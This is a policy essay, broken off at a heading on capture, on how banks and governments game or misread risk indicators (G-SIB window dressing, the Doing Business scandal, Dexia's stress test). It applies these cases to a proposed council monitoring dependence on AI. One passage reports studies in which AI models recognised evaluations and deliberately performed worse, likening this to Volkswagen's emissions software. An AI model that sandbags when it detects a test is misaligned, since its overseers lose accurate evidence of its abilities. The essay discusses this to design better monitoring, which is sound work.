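The best-measured case of indicator gaming comes from the rules for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. Each year the Basel Committee scores large banks for their systemic importance, and banks with higher scores must hold more capital. When the Financial Stability Board published its 2026 list in November, BNP Paribas moved up a level and its extra capital requirement rose from 1.5% to 2%, as Gandel (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*.

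A bank's score is its average share of the activity of all the large banks in the exercise, across a dozen indicators such as total size, lending to other financial firms and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). A bank that reaches 130 basis points (1.3%) joins the list and must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises to 1.5% at 230 basis points and again every 100 points after that. For years, ten of the original twelve indicators, with about 87% of the weight, came from the bank's balance sheet on a single day at the end of its financial year.

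If a bank with a score of 240 and €500 billion of risk-weighted assets reduces its activity just before the reporting date and its score falls to 220, its extra capital requirement falls from 1.5% to 1%, which frees €2.5 billion. It can increase its activity again in January. Regulators call this "window dressing".

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, tested whether euro-area banks lower their systemic-importance scores at year-end. They used supervisors' quarterly data on 97 banks from 2014 to 2017 to estimate each bank's score throughout the year. The average bank's score hardly changed. Banks that had to report to the Basel Committee cut theirs by about 3 points at year-end, and the eight global systemically important banks cut theirs by a further 8. The cuts were larger at banks close to a threshold, which had the most to gain, and at banks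 with many short-term loans they could easily let lapse.

Using a larger sample of 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated that G-SIBs' scores fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and by more than 70 at some of them. Without these falls, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter treatment in at least one year, three by joining the list and ten by moving to a higher level. Together they saved more than €31 billion in capital a year. Garcia and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because they compared year-ends with other quarter-ends, when banks also shrink their balance sheets.

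Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, such as taxes, deposit insurance contributions and customers who want to hold cash. Some G-SIBs already faced a national capital requirement at least as high as the global one, so a lower global score would not have reduced the capital they had to hold. But Garcia and colleagues found that these banks cut their scores no more than ordinary reporting banks did.

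The strongest test came from Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, which used data on 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. Before the rules took effect in 2016, banks near a threshold and banks far from one behaved alike at year-end. Afterwards, those near a threshold cut their derivatives much more. Naylor and colleagues attributed about half of the year-end fall in derivatives to the G-SIB rules, equal to contracts with a face value of €30 trillion, or about 5% of the world total. Their evidence for short-term secured loans was weaker, and they drew no strong conclusion from it.

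The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* questions the regulators' case. The Forum speaks for the largest American banks, which would lose a way of lowering their capital requirements if regulators changed how they measure the scores. Its doubts carry less weight because three teams with different samples reached similar results. It is still uncertain how much of the year-end fall is deliberate. Naylor and colleagues estimate that about half of the fall in derivatives has some other cause.

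A dependence council that assessed AI suppliers once a year would create the same temptation. Suppose stricter duties applied to any company serving at least 30% of a country's hospitals on 31 December. A company with 31% could ask a few hospitals to let their contracts lapse at Christmas and sign again in January.

### Pressure on the people who make an index

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index could be gamed by the countries it ranked and distorted by pressure on its staff. From 2003, the annual report compared how easily a small firm could complete tasks such as registering, getting a building permit or paying taxes. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, set a target of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of the reforms were real, but in India the index covered only Mumbai and Delhi, so the country could climb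 without any change for a firm in a small town.

In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank had hired to investigate irregularities, reported that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition of the index after pressure from senior officials. The change kept China at its previous rank of 78th instead of letting it fall to 85th. At the time, the Bank wanted its member governments, including China's, to support an increase in its capital. The report implicated Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, and she disputed its account. The Bank abandoned the index in the same month the report came out.

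The case complicates one of the remedies for gaming. Garcia and colleagues want supervisors to use their judgement to correct scores that banks have artificially lowered, and the G-SIB rules already let authorities designate a bank below the threshold in exceptional cases. Judgement would let a council disregard a Christmas gap in contracts, but powerful people could put pressure on the officials who exercise it. A council could reduce this risk by publishing the original figure beside any correction, with the reason and the name of the official who approved it.

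### Clean reports before a crisis

A monitor can also mislead when nobody has manipulated its figures. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's work for its board, found that the Fund had given few clear warnings of the coming crisis when it monitored the world economy from 2004 to 2007. In April 2007, months before credit markets seized up, the Fund still expected robust growth in that year and the next. It had also praised the light regulation and financial innovation in the United States and Britain that later proved dangerous. Its staff remained optimistic about Iceland in 2007, even though the banks' assets there had grown to nearly ten times the size of the economy. The banks collapsed the following year.

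The evaluators blamed groupthink, a belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have a major crisis, and economic models that left out much of the financial system. Staff were also reluctant to voice unpopular views. The evaluators did not think missing data were the main cause, because staff had ignored or misread some of the data they had. In 2005 the Fund's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had warned publicly that financial innovation might be making the world riskier, but his warning had little influence on the Fund's work. A dependence council could fail in the same way if its economists assumed that organisations can always switch suppliers and nobody wanted to disagree.

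A test can give false reassurance by measuring the wrong danger, as happened with the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published a stress test of 90 banks, which estimated how much capital each would have left after a severe recession. Eight banks fell below the pass mark of 5% of risk-weighted assets, but Dexia passed easily with 10.4%. In October the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it. Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and the three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing.

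Dexia had used short-term loans to buy bonds that would not be repaid for many years. When lenders lost confidence in the summer and autumn of 2011, it could not renew those loans. It also had to hand over increasing amounts of collateral on contracts that protected it against changes in interest rates. The stress test had measured whether Dexia could absorb losses, not whether it would run out of cash. The test was also lenient on government bonds. Banks did not have to mark down most of the ones they planned to keep until repayment, at a time when investors were beginning to doubt that Greece would repay.

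A council could make Dexia's kind of mistake by asking every hospital how long it could run without its AI records system. If all could manage for a week, the council might report that the country was well prepared. The answers would not cover a system that stayed online but gave the same wrong drug dose in every hospital, because staff would have no reason to switch it off.

### Mehta's answers to gaming and false assurance

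In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important way his early-warning system could fail. He takes his main remedy from bank rules. Banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and lower estimates reduce the capital they must hold. According to an earlier study by Behn and others, which Behn and colleagues cite in later work, large German banks using their own models systematically underestimated the risk of default.

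The Basel Committee responded with an "output floor", which prevents a bank from using its own model to bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion, the bank must count €72.5 billion.

For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables that any trained assessor could use to rate a model's autonomy and reach. If the owner of Model X, Mehta's hypothetical research agent, claimed an autonomy of 0.40 instead of 0.70 and a reach of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the score would fall from 3.15 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁴, a drop of more than four-fifths. Mehta does not give a percentage for the floor, but at Basel's 72.5% the score could not fall below about 2.3 × 10²⁵.

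Companies would also have to publish their own score beside the standard one, so that anyone could see a large gap. Outside auditors could check the ratings, with penalties for serious misreporting. Mehta designed the scores to limit one another. A company could not gain by testing a model less, because too few hours of testing would bring stricter controls. He would count repeated work for less, to stop companies from building up hours by repeating easy tests.

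The Basel floor is too new for anyone to be sure whether it works. Regulators agreed on it in 2017, then delayed it by a year and gave banks five years to adjust. By early 2026 the United States and Britain had not adopted the standards that contain it, according to A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026). American regulators have since proposed that the largest banks use a single standard method instead of two parallel calculations, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). That would leave banks less room to choose their own assumptions. A dependence council could limit such choices in the same way by writing one standard questionnaire.

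Mehta also considers the objection that his ratios and tiers could give false assurance, because they look rigorous but lack the conditions that make such tools work in banking. AI companies have no balance sheet of capabilities to audit, no market continually reprices their risk, and no central bank can step in if the safeguards fail. Mehta accepts this, but replies that he is copying the function of the Basel rules, not their exact form, and that his scores are measuring tools for a pilot to calibrate and, if necessary, prove wrong.

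The strength of that answer depends on what the pilot measures. Mehta's planned exercises would record how quickly officials sort reports and contain a breach, and how well they disclose it. These measures are useful, but they would not show whether models with low scores go on to cause little harm.

His scale could also give false reassurance without any gaming. He rates autonomy relative to the most independent system in the industry, so an unchanged model's rating falls whenever a rival releases a system more independent than the current leader. If the leading system became twice as autonomous, Model X's cautious rating would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43, and its cautious score would fall from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. The coordinator could prevent this by lowering the threshold at the same time.

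The G-SIB score has a similar weakness because it measures each bank's share of the total. If every bank doubled its derivatives, no bank's score would change. A dependence council would need to publish totals as well as shares, or it could report a stable market while the number of hospitals relying on AI doubled.

### Averages, surprise checks and error ranges

Averaging over time is the most direct remedy for window dressing. If only one day counted, the bank with a score of 240 could get below 230 by falling to 220 on that day. If the score were a daily average over the year, the bank would have to stay at 220 for more than half the year, which would be a real reduction in size.

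There is good evidence that using averages reduces window dressing. Garcia and colleagues cite a study of American banks by Allen and Saunders (1992), which found that much of it disappeared when regulators made more use of quarterly averages. Naylor and colleagues cite a more recent comparison of rules on bank capital relative to total size. It found that EU banks, which could report quarter-end figures, withdrew from short-term lending markets at quarter-end much more than banks in countries that required daily averages.

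Regulators have been slow to act on window dressing. The Basel Committee called it "unacceptable" in 2018, and in 2024 proposed using averages over the reporting year for the G-SIB score, as Finadium reported. The committee published its final amendments on 16 October 2026, 15 years after it first designed the score, and opened a review of the scoring method the same day (Basel Committee, 2026). In the United States, the Federal Reserve has also proposed averages, along with smaller jumps between levels, so that a bank gains less by falling just under a threshold.

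ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, and two other groups want regulators to average banks' derivatives using monthly rather than daily figures. They say that banks regularly cancel offsetting contracts, and that daily figures would count the contracts that build up in between. That is a reasonable point, but if the monthly figures came from known dates, a bank could lower its whole average by shrinking its derivatives holdings on those 12 days a year.

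Averages can also hide a sudden change. If a supplier served 20% of hospitals for 11 months and 60% in December, its average for the year would be about 23%. A council could use the average or the latest figure, whichever was higher, to catch the jump and keep a brief dip from hiding high dependence. Averaging wouldn't help with the benefits office, where the sign-off rate is a misleading 100% every day.

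Surprise checks are better suited to that case. Suppose an office reviews files properly on half of its working days and rushes through them on the rest. If inspectors came on five days chosen at random, they would have only a 3% chance of seeing proper reviews every time. If they announced their visits, the office could review files properly on all five days.

The test must also look like ordinary work. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. Researchers had found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. AI systems raise a similar problem. Mehta cites studies in which models recognised an evaluation and deliberately performed worse. A council that wanted to know how often hospitals' systems err together would get better evidence from test cases mixed into the normal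 queue than from a separate exam.

Error ranges help readers see how uncertain a figure is. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen hospitals have no fallback, the true share in a large country is probably between 12% and 28%. If a council published only "20%", people might take a later result of 16% as progress, when chance alone could explain the difference.

No range would have saved Dexia, because the error came from a question nobody asked. A council should therefore also list the dangers it did not check, and publish how often its methods miss problems that a drill later reveals. Suppose a sector has a 10% chance of a serious hidden weakness, and the council never raises a false alarm. A clean report lowers that chance to about 4% if the council catches six weaknesses in ten, but only to about 9% if it catches one in ten.

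### When a flawed monitor is worse than none

Whether a council with these faults would do more harm than good depends on how much it gets fixed and how much it makes others relax. Suppose it finds a share *d* of the hidden weaknesses, and organisations repair them. Suppose also that its clean reports lead people to drop other precautions, so that each weakness it missed does *k* times as much damage as before. Compared with having no council, the expected damage is:

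(1 − d) × k

The council is worse than nothing if it increases the damage from unrepaired weaknesses by more than its repairs prevent. If it gets half of the weaknesses repaired, the damage from the rest would have to more than double for that to happen. If it gets only a tenth repaired, an increase of about 11% would be enough.

There is little evidence on how large *k* is. Dexia's good stress test result did not reassure its lenders for long, and they withdrew within months. The IMF's optimism before 2008 may have done more harm, because governments and banks shared it and the Fund was one of the few bodies that could have contradicted them. But they were already optimistic, and nobody can say how many would have acted differently if the Fund had said nothing. The danger is probably greatest where people have no other source of information. Bank lenders had share prices and their own analysts,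 but a hospital manager who wants to know whether the whole region relies on one AI supplier would have only the council's report.

The design of the council affects both numbers. Pass marks raise *k*, because an organisation that has passed has an excuse to stop looking. A council would do better to publish what each sector could not do in a drill, without declaring anyone safe. It should also be careful about attaching penalties to its figures, because automatic penalties may push organisations to fix their weaknesses but also give them a reason to game the figures. For one of his indicators, Mehta suggests a compromise borrowed from central banking. The official in charge must respond to the number in public but keeps the final decision, so a company that lowered its figure by gaming it could not be sure of escaping stricter rules.

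A council that can only publish findings is less likely to have its figures gamed, because organisations gain less from good figures. But *d* includes only the weaknesses that somebody repairs. If hospitals and suppliers could ignore the findings, *d* would be close to zero, and even slight complacency would leave the country worse off than having no council.

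## What financial stability councils have been able to do

Supporters of a dependence council model it on three financial councils, which have existed for about fifteen years, long enough to show how often a body that finds a risk can get someone to reduce it. FSOC can put a firm under stricter rules. The ESRB can require authorities to respond to its recommendations, and the FSB relies on its members to turn what they agree into national law.

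### FSOC's power to designate firms

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It has ten voting members, most of them heads of financial regulators, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. Most of its powers are mild. It can gather information, bring regulators together and recommend stricter rules for a financial activity, but a regulator can reject a recommendation if it explains why in writing. In *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a proposal for new guidance, FSOC says it expects its usual response to a risk to be "relatively informal".

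The US Financial Stability Oversight Council's one strong power is to designate a non-bank financial company, such as an insurer, whose failure or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, or seven of the ten voting members. The Treasury secretary must be among them and so can block any designation alone.

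FSOC has used this power on four companies. In 2013 it designated the insurers AIG and Prudential Financial and the lender GE Capital, and in December 2014 it added the insurer MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation. She found that FSOC had broken its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and that it had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost the company. FSOC appealed, but the government dropped the appeal in January 2018, after a change of president.

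FSOC released GE Capital from designation in June 2016 because the company had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing. This is the best evidence that designation can reduce a risk, although GE also had commercial reasons to sell. FSOC released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, and it has not designated a non-bank company since.

The rules for designation have changed with each administration. Under guidance from 2019, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had to deal first with risky activities across the industry. It could designate a company only if that failed, and only after comparing the costs and benefits. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped these requirements. The U.S. Treasury announced that FSOC voted unanimously in March 2026 to propose restoring them. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026),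 a law firm, notes that the cost-benefit test is consistent with the MetLife ruling.

The proposal would also raise the threshold to a threat that could inflict "severe damage" on the wider economy, and would generally give a company or its regulators 180 days to fix the problem before designation. *Back to the Future* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, concluded that the changes would make the path to designation longer and narrower. In July FSOC was still working on the final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

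A dependence council would struggle to justify designating a supplier if it had to pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose that a failure of the AI system most hospitals share would cost €10 billion, that designating its supplier would halve the damage, and that the extra rules would cost €50 million a year. Designation would then be worth its cost only if the chance of a failure were above 1% a year. But 20 years without a failure would barely help to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so the supplier's lawyers could always defend the lower figure.

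FSOC rarely reached the stage of weighing costs. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) covers December 2019 to July 2024. Auditors found that the committee responsible for designations never met in that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that nobody had identified or selected a company for designation. The auditors found no fault with FSOC's wider monitoring, which other committees carry out, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under review.

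The audit does not show whether FSOC made no designations because no company deserved one or because it had stopped looking. The looser 2023 guidance was in force for only the last eight months of the period, so the lack of designations is weak evidence about whether easier rules would have led to more.

### FSOC's work on AI

FSOC named AI as a vulnerability in the financial system for the first time in its 2023 annual report (Sandra Lee, *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, 2024). The council recommended that regulators monitor AI and build up their expertise.

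The emphasis of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) then changed. In the letter that opens its *2025 Annual Report*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that financial stability depends on economic growth, because debts become easier to repay as incomes rise. He wants FSOC to ask whether regulation itself holds growth back. The report's chapter on AI is mostly about the technology's benefits. A new working group will monitor the risks, look for ways regulators can use AI, and give companies a forum to point out rules that hinder adoption.

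FSOC also began an AI Innovation Series, which brings together banks, technology companies and regulators to discuss valuable uses of AI, cybersecurity and the implications for financial stability (U.S. Treasury, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*). Four discussions had taken place by July 2026. At its September meeting, FSOC received a quarterly briefing that covered financial and technological innovation, judged the financial system resilient, and approved a $9.3 million budget for the next fiscal year (Newsroom America, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

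The closest FSOC's annual report comes to discussing dependence on AI is a remark that small banks take on "dependencies, limitations, and risks" when they buy AI from outside suppliers, because they do not fully control the tools. FSOC did not propose to measure those dependencies.

Members of Congress who want FSOC to do more on AI have mostly worried about investment. Twenty-two members of the House asked FSOC, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Foster (2025), to study what would happen to the financial system if the value of AI companies and data centres fell sharply. Such a study would help banks that have lent money for data centres, but it would not help a hospital that can no longer treat patients without AI.

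The law allows FSOC to consider risks that begin outside finance, so it could consider a nationwide AI failure that threatened banks or markets, but not one whose harm stayed within hospitals or courts. FSOC can designate only financial companies for Federal Reserve supervision, so it could not designate an AI developer, however many banks relied on it.

### The ESRB's recommendations

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which began work in 2011, brings together the EU's central bank governors and financial supervisors. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it. The ESRB can issue warnings, which describe a danger, and recommendations, which ask a government or an authority to take a particular step by a deadline, but it cannot order anyone to act. Recipients of a recommendation must act on it or justify not doing so, a rule known as "act or explain". The ESRB can keep a warning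 or recommendation confidential, or publish it to add pressure.

The European Systemic Risk Board's record on housing shows how slowly warnings and recommendations can work. In November 2016 it publicly warned eight countries about risks building up in their housing markets. In September 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden) because it judged that they needed to do more. Some of the six had tightened their rules since the warnings, but low interest rates had kept house prices and household debt rising.

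Germany acted faster once it received a recommendation. The ESRB warned it in 2019 and issued a recommendation in December 2021. The next month, before the ESRB published the recommendation, German supervisors announced that banks would have to hold more capital, including an extra layer against home loans. The timing suggests that the recommendation helped, though German officials had concerns of their own.

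Other requests took much longer. In 2011 the ESRB asked every member state to name an authority responsible for macroprudential policy and to have its legal powers in place by mid-2013. Italy did not create its committee until a decree of December 2023. In 2016 the ESRB asked national authorities to fill gaps in their data on property markets by the end of 2020, and in 2019 it extended the deadline. A council on AI dependence would start with much larger gaps in its data.

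The ESRB publishes grades for how well countries have followed its recommendations, and the grades have generally been good. They show whether an authority took the step the ESRB asked for, not whether the risk fell. Countries also comply more easily with requests that match what they already planned to do, so the grades probably overstate the ESRB's influence.

The ESRB has so far relied on its scientists for its work on AI. In December 2025 its Advisory Scientific Committee published the study that raised the possibility of "extreme societal dependency". The committee ranked the difficulty of monitoring AI systems as the feature of AI most likely to make financial crises worse, followed by the small number of providers. It also listed the use of similar models and excessive trust. It pointed out that a failure in an AI system running a power grid could paralyse digital payments and quickly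 become a financial crisis.

The committee's proposals are limited to finance. They include adjusting how much capital and cash banks must hold, labelling financial products that use AI, making AI providers and users bear more of the risk, and giving supervisors more staff and better technology. The committee acknowledged that the main companies developing AI are outside financial supervisors' authority. It advises the ESRB, so its study does not oblige anyone to act or to explain why they have not.

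### The FSB's agreements

The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Its influence comes from its members, who have legal powers at home. Its list of the world's most important banks has force only because national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital.

In 2013 the FSB published a similar list of nine globally important insurers, including MetLife. In 2022 it replaced the list with a framework covering the whole insurance industry. FSOC's proposal would likewise focus on risky activities before designating companies.

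The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) recent work on AI is advisory. In June 2026 the FSB published a draft "menu" of 12 sound practices for banks and other financial institutions, asked for comments by 22 July, and "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The first four cover how an institution governs AI, the next six cover developing and using it, and the last two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers (RegTech Analyst, *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*). The final version is due later in the year (Scottish Financial News, *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*, 2026).

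According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026), the FSB wrote in its draft that people may find it "difficult or impossible" to override or repair what AI agents have done. It suggested that institutions treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their staff controls to them. That would help a bank keep track of its agents, but it would not ensure that the bank kept enough people who could do the agents' work.

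In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers about the most advanced AI models. His most immediate concern was cyberattacks. He called on governments to support safe model releases and stressed that critical technology suppliers must be resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The FSB is considering what it can do "within its mandate and expertise", which do not cover hospitals, schools or courts.

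### One finding and three councils

Suppose a dependence council finds that 140 of a country's 200 hospitals use the same provider's AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. At most of these hospitals, the nurses have stopped practising how to do this themselves. The system works well and nobody has broken a law.

A council with FSOC's powers, extended to cover AI suppliers, could try to designate the provider. Under the rules proposed in 2026, it would first ask existing regulators to deal with the risk. If they did not, it would have to give the provider time to make changes, compare the costs and benefits, hold a hearing if the provider asked, and win seven of ten votes. The provider could then sue. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached the last stage of FSOC's review. FSOC designated it 17 months later, and a court overturned the designation 15 months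 after that. In those 32 months, a provider that released a new model every six months would have replaced the hospitals' system five times.

Designation would also place the duties on the provider, which might have to improve its backups and give notice before withdrawing a model. These duties would not restore the triage skills of nurses who had come to rely on the model.

A council like the ESRB might recommend to the health ministry that, by the end of the following year, every hospital be able to triage patients by hand for three days. The ministry would have to agree or explain its refusal. If it replied that hospitals had no money for training, the council could publicly call the answer inadequate. After that, it would have to rely on parliament or voters to put pressure on the ministry.

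A council like the Financial Stability Board would bring health ministries together. It might discover that hospitals in six countries relied on the same AI provider, which no national council could see from its own data. The ministries could agree on good practice and review each other's progress, but hospital boards would be free to ignore the guidance.

In all three cases somebody else would have to pay for the training, which illustrates the objection that such a council would have no power to act. This is less of a problem for the financial councils because their members are the regulators. When FSOC's members agree that banks are taking too much risk, some of those members can change the rules for banks. A dependence council made up of independent experts would lack this advantage, and one made up of regulators would have nobody to represent the ordinary offices that have no regulator.

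### Who holds the levers

Several existing powers could reduce dependence on AI. The table shows how each might apply to the hospitals and who could use it.

| Lever | What it could require | Who holds it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit and continuity plans | Proof that a hospital can triage by hand, or change supplier, within a set time | Health ministries and regulators; financial regulators for banks | Most offices have no regulator to ask for a plan |
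| Supplier diversity | A limit on one supplier's share of public contracts; data that can move between systems | Public purchasing bodies and competition authorities | Different suppliers may use the same model |
| Human participation minimums | Enough trained staff to make or overturn decisions | Legislators, data protection authorities and the bodies that enforce AI laws | Staff can sign off decisions without checking them |
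| Oversight of critical suppliers | Inspections, recovery tests and notice before a service ends | In finance, British and EU authorities | Nothing equivalent covers suppliers to most other sectors |

Exit and continuity plans are the tool that addresses dependence most directly. British financial regulators require banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption that customers or the financial system could bear. Since March 2025, firms have had to show that they can stay within these limits. A similar rule for hospitals would set the longest time that patients could safely wait if the triage system failed. It would apply to any hospital that used AI triage, so the council would not have to win a legal battle over one provider.

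The health ministry could encourage supplier diversity by limiting each provider to 40% of hospitals. The limit would have to apply to models as well as suppliers, because hospitals using the same model through different suppliers would still share its errors. The limit could also push some hospitals onto less accurate systems.

The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so once the rules for these uses apply, hospitals will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems. The Act requires oversight of a working system, but a nurse who is good at spotting strange recommendations might still be unable to triage a crowded waiting room without the system's help. To limit dependence, a minimum standard for human participation would have to specify how many staff must be able to do the whole job and how often they must practise it.

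The most developed regime for overseeing the financial sector's technology suppliers is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. EU supervisors name the technology companies that are critical to the sector, and can demand information from them, inspect them and make recommendations. They can fine a company that withholds information. If a company rejects a recommendation, they cannot fine it, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service. The supervisors named 19 companies in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models.

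Britain has a similar regime, under which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical and the financial regulators oversee them. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet named any company. Until the Treasury names one, the regulators have no suppliers to oversee under the regime.

American regulators also lack some powers. In 2025 FSOC asked Congress, as it had in earlier years, to give the housing finance regulator adequate powers over the outside companies that serve the institutions it supervises. If a council chaired by the Treasury secretary cannot get these powers for one of its members, a new council should not expect to get powers over AI suppliers quickly.

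### The cost of slowing adoption

Companies would object that using these levers delays useful technology. Bessent makes a similar complaint about banking, arguing that regulators usually assess each new rule in isolation and rarely consider the combined burden. FSOC's annual report says that costly bank rules have pushed lending to less regulated companies. Something similar could happen with AI if hospitals had to complete so much paperwork for approved systems that staff used chatbots on their phones instead.

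A delay in using AI could postpone large benefits. FSOC cites studies estimating that generative AI raises the productivity of individual workers who use it by 12% to 56%. These estimates are for particular tasks, and gains for a whole hospital would probably be smaller.

Whether a rule does more good than harm can depend on when it applies. Suppose AI triage prevents 100 serious mistakes a year across the 200 hospitals, and a rule delays adoption by six months because each hospital must have a proven fallback before it can start. The delay leads to 50 mistakes that AI triage would have prevented. If an outage happens once in 20 years and the fallback prevents 60 mistakes each time, the rule prevents an average of three mistakes a year, so it would take almost 17 years to make up for the delay.

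Hospitals could instead start using the system immediately and have two years to prove that their fallback works. This avoids the harm from delay but leaves a small risk of an outage in the meantime. British regulators took this approach with impact tolerances, giving firms three years to meet them. But a long transition makes a fallback harder to establish, because nurses forget how to triage by hand. The best rule might let hospitals adopt AI at once but require them to keep practising manual triage from the first day.

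The complaint is strongest when a rule applies equally to every use of AI. If a museum's ticket chatbot fails for a week, visitors can queue, so writing a continuity plan would waste the museum's time. A council could answer much of the complaint by using drills to find where an outage or a shared error would do serious harm, and recommending rules only there.

### Where the financial analogy fails

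Like Mehta's scores, a dependence council would lack the central bank, market prices and balance sheets that support bank regulation.

A central bank can act as lender of last resort because it can create money. In March 2020, when investors stopped buying companies' short-term debt, the Federal Reserve set up a facility to support that market. No institution can create 1,000 trained triage nurses that way. A government could keep a copy of an older AI model and enough computers to run it for all 140 hospitals. This would help in an outage unless the older model had the same fault as the one that failed, but the hospitals would remain as dependent on AI as before.

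Market prices give financial regulators an early warning. To judge a company's risk of getting into trouble, FSOC proposes to use measures such as "distance to default", which uses the company's share price and debts to estimate how close it is to being unable to pay. This works only for the kind of trouble that investors expect. Anthropic took two models offline in June because of a government order, not a shortage of money. Market prices also don't measure whether a hospital's staff could manage without the models.

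Balance sheets let supervisors check one firm's records against another's, since a loan that a bank lists as an asset should appear as a debt on the borrower's balance sheet. The loss of a skill leaves no such record. A hospital's accounts might show that it spends less on nurses, but not whether the remaining nurses can still triage patients without AI.

AI also changes faster than banking. Bank regulators watch credit build up over several years, while *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes to track AI capabilities over weeks to a few quarters. A council that took 17 months to decide, as FSOC did with MetLife, would often be ruling on a system that customers had already replaced. But dependence changes more slowly than the models. Nurses who have lost their skills do not regain them when the hospital installs a new model, so a slow council could still be useful if it concentrated on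 the hospitals rather than the models.

In some ways a dependence council would have an easier job. A public warning that a bank is weak can make the bank fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A report that hospitals share a triage system would not make them all abandon it at once, so the council could publish more freely than a bank supervisor, as long as it left out details that would help an attacker.

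Payment systems and clearing houses may be a better model for an AI council than banks or insurers. In 2012 FSOC designated eight of these "financial market utilities", services that many firms must use to complete trades and payments. Users depend on them to keep running, much as the hospitals depend on their AI provider, and the main question for regulators is how quickly the service can recover. Unlike the four non-bank companies, all eight have kept their designations.

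### Whether publishing findings is enough

Supporters can reply that a council does not need powers of its own, because publishing a finding may push others to act. A hospital director who reads that 140 hospitals share one system may start asking questions, and so may journalists, insurers and opposition politicians.

FSOC's best example concerns money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts although deposit insurance doesn't cover them. Investors rushed to withdraw their money in the 2008 crisis. In 2012 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds, could not persuade enough of her fellow commissioners to support reform. That November FSOC published its own proposed recommendations, and in 2014 the commission adopted new rules.

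The pressure seems to have worked, but the new rules did not solve the problem. In March 2020 investors again withdrew heavily from some of the funds, and the Federal Reserve had to step in. Many researchers think one of the 2014 rules, which let funds block withdrawals when their cash ran low, gave investors a reason to leave early. The commission changed the rules again in 2023.

In the money market case, the commission already had the power to make the rules, and its head sat on FSOC. A dependence council might lack both advantages. When the recipient of a recommendation had neither the power to act nor much interest in acting, the financial councils have waited years, as the ESRB did for Italy. Germany's quick response in 2022 fits this pattern, because its supervisors already had the capital tools they used.

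Publication should therefore work reasonably well for the hospitals. A health ministry can fund training, and a law could require it to answer the council's recommendations within, say, 90 days and send its reply to parliament. A similar step in FSOC's 2026 proposal would require financial regulators to tell FSOC in writing what they planned to do about a risk and by when.

It would work much less well for a finding about ordinary offices. Suppose the council reported that 70% of a country's small firms ran their payroll through one AI system and could not pay their staff without it. No regulator supervises payroll in small firms, so nobody would have a duty to reply. Each firm might agree that the situation was dangerous and still do nothing, because a firm that kept a fallback would bear the full cost and barely change the risk to the country.

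## Capture by industry and pressure from government

A council that mostly works by publishing findings needs people to believe them. The companies and ministries that a finding would embarrass have reasons to influence what the council measures, whom it hires and whether it survives.

### How capture works

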